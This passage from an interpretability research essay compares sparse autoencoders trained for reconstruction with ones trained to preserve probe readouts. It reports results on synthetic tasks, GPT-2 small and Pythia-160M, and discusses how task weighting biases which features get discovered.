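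Dropping the nuisance direction adds 9 times as much squared error as dropping the ordinary task direction, and 3.24 times as much readout distortion, so a compressor with room for only one of them should keep the nuisance in both cases. Both penalties rise with s, so if every target counts equally, the best compressor keeps the top principal components under either loss.

Changing the order requires giving some tasks more weight. If ω is the weight on targets along a direction, the compressor keeps the directions with the largest values of

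$$\omega\left(\frac{s}{1+s}\right)^2$$

The task direction therefore replaces the nuisance only if its weight is more than 3.24 times as large. Even an infinitely strong nuisance would raise this threshold only to 4.

The faint direction does not benefit in this way. It would need about 98 times the nuisance's weight, although their variances differ by a factor of only 90. The new loss levels off for strong directions but falls with the square of s for weak ones, so how much it protects a rare or weak feature depends on the ridge penalty, which the researcher chooses.

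This ranking assumes that the task weights align with the principal components, and it ignores sparsity, so the features an SAE learns may not follow it.

### From synthetic tasks to GPT-2

Deshpande's SAEs are trained to minimize a weighted sum of reconstruction error and readout distortion. The reconstruction term is necessary because readout distortion doesn't change if every reconstruction is rotated in the same way. Probes refitted to the rotated reconstructions would work perfectly, but the language model's later layers couldn't use those activations.

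In a synthetic test, the important features were weaker than the others, and the loss gave extra weight to tasks that depended on them. Training with this loss reduced distortion on new tasks from the same family by 25.3 percent compared with reconstruction training, without reducing reconstruction quality. The improvement appeared in all ten training runs.

Some of the reduction in distortion didn't depend on choosing the right tasks. In a control, Deshpande shuffled the task targets across examples, and the correct targets gave only 14.1 percent less distortion than the shuffled ones. Compared with the full reduction, this implies that the shuffled version reduced distortion by roughly 13 percent, about half of the full gain. Changing the weight on the chosen tasks by a factor of 16 made little difference, and the threshold from the simpler model did not appear.

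The main experiment on GPT-2 small used random targets and weighted all directions equally, with no chosen task. It included three pairs of SAEs, each SAE with 16,384 latents and a target of 32 active latents. The two SAEs in each pair had the same starting weights and training text. The table shows how the decoder-preserving SAE differed from the ordinary one.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Readout distortion | −10.6 to −11.4% |
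| Reconstruction error | −0.1 to −0.3% |
| KL divergence on web text | −1.0 to −2.6% |
| Accuracy on indirect-object identification | −0.9 to −2.4 points |

The size of the first change partly reflects the weight on distortion, which Deshpande chose before these runs. It was the smallest weight that, in shorter runs, had reduced distortion by at least 10 percent while keeping reconstruction error within 1 percent of the ordinary SAE's. A larger weight reduced distortion by about 24 percent but raised reconstruction error by 7 percent.

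The gain was also uneven. The new SAE was clearly better on 67 to 69 percent of random targets, and the ordinary one on 9 to 10 percent. The drop on indirect-object identification shows that an average gain can hide a loss on one behaviour. GPT-2's later layers can't adjust to a changed reconstruction the way a refitted probe can.

For real concepts, the evidence is discouraging. Deshpande trained one pair of SAEs on Pythia-160M and tested classifiers on 113 labelled tasks, grouped into 60 families. When the classifiers used five latents, the new SAE's average AUC was 0.004 lower. Probes on the full reconstructions are a fairer test, because the loss is meant to protect the reconstructions but doesn't require concepts to fit into a few latents. Their performance hardly changed either.

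Random targets are arbitrary lists of numbers assigned to groups of 128 tokens, and most don't correspond to anything a person would want to detect. Ordinary SAEs may already preserve common concepts well enough that better average readouts don't help. A proper test would need to give extra weight to a real task that ordinary reconstructions handle badly, such as recognizing harmful requests in unfamiliar jailbreaks. Deshpande lists task weights based on real prediction problems as future work.

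### Distinctions nobody chose

A dictionary fitted to chosen tasks is poorly suited to discovering what nobody thought to look for. In Deshpande's formulation, if a task family has zero weight, the distortion term doesn't penalize damage to it, and only the reconstruction term limits that damage. Weighting all tasks equally avoids choosing among them, but in the simplified model it can't prevent a stronger direction from displacing a weak one.

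Makelov and colleagues face the same problem with labels. They report that how well their supervised dictionaries worked depended crucially on the choice of attributes, and they could choose well because other researchers had already studied the circuit. Researchers studying a behaviour that nobody understands would have no such work to guide their choice.

Training on the model's output avoids naming a task, but it still makes a choice. The average KL divergence on web text gives a feature a value of roughly

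$$p \times \text{average change in predictions when the feature is missing}$$

This objective replaces the squared magnitude in the first section's formula with something closer to usefulness. Frequency still counts, so a feature that matters greatly on one token in ten million remains a poor use of a latent. A feature that the model computes on web text but acts on only in conversations, or only under unusual conditions, could have almost no value under this objective, even though a safety audit may need exactly that feature.

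The later-layer term reduces this risk by preserving information that later layers carry even when the predictions don't depend on it. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that the term can also encourage less functionally important features. Any loss broad enough to preserve unexpected structure will also preserve some structure that turns out to be useless.

I think the objection counts against replacing general dictionaries with specialized ones, but not against using both. Training for reconstruction also biases discovery, toward whatever is common and strong. A researcher could explore with a reconstruction-trained dictionary, then train another for a specific task once they know what to look for. The SAE that learned textbook concepts from a general SAE's leftover error already works similarly, and researchers could add the task weights to its loss without changing the general dictionary.
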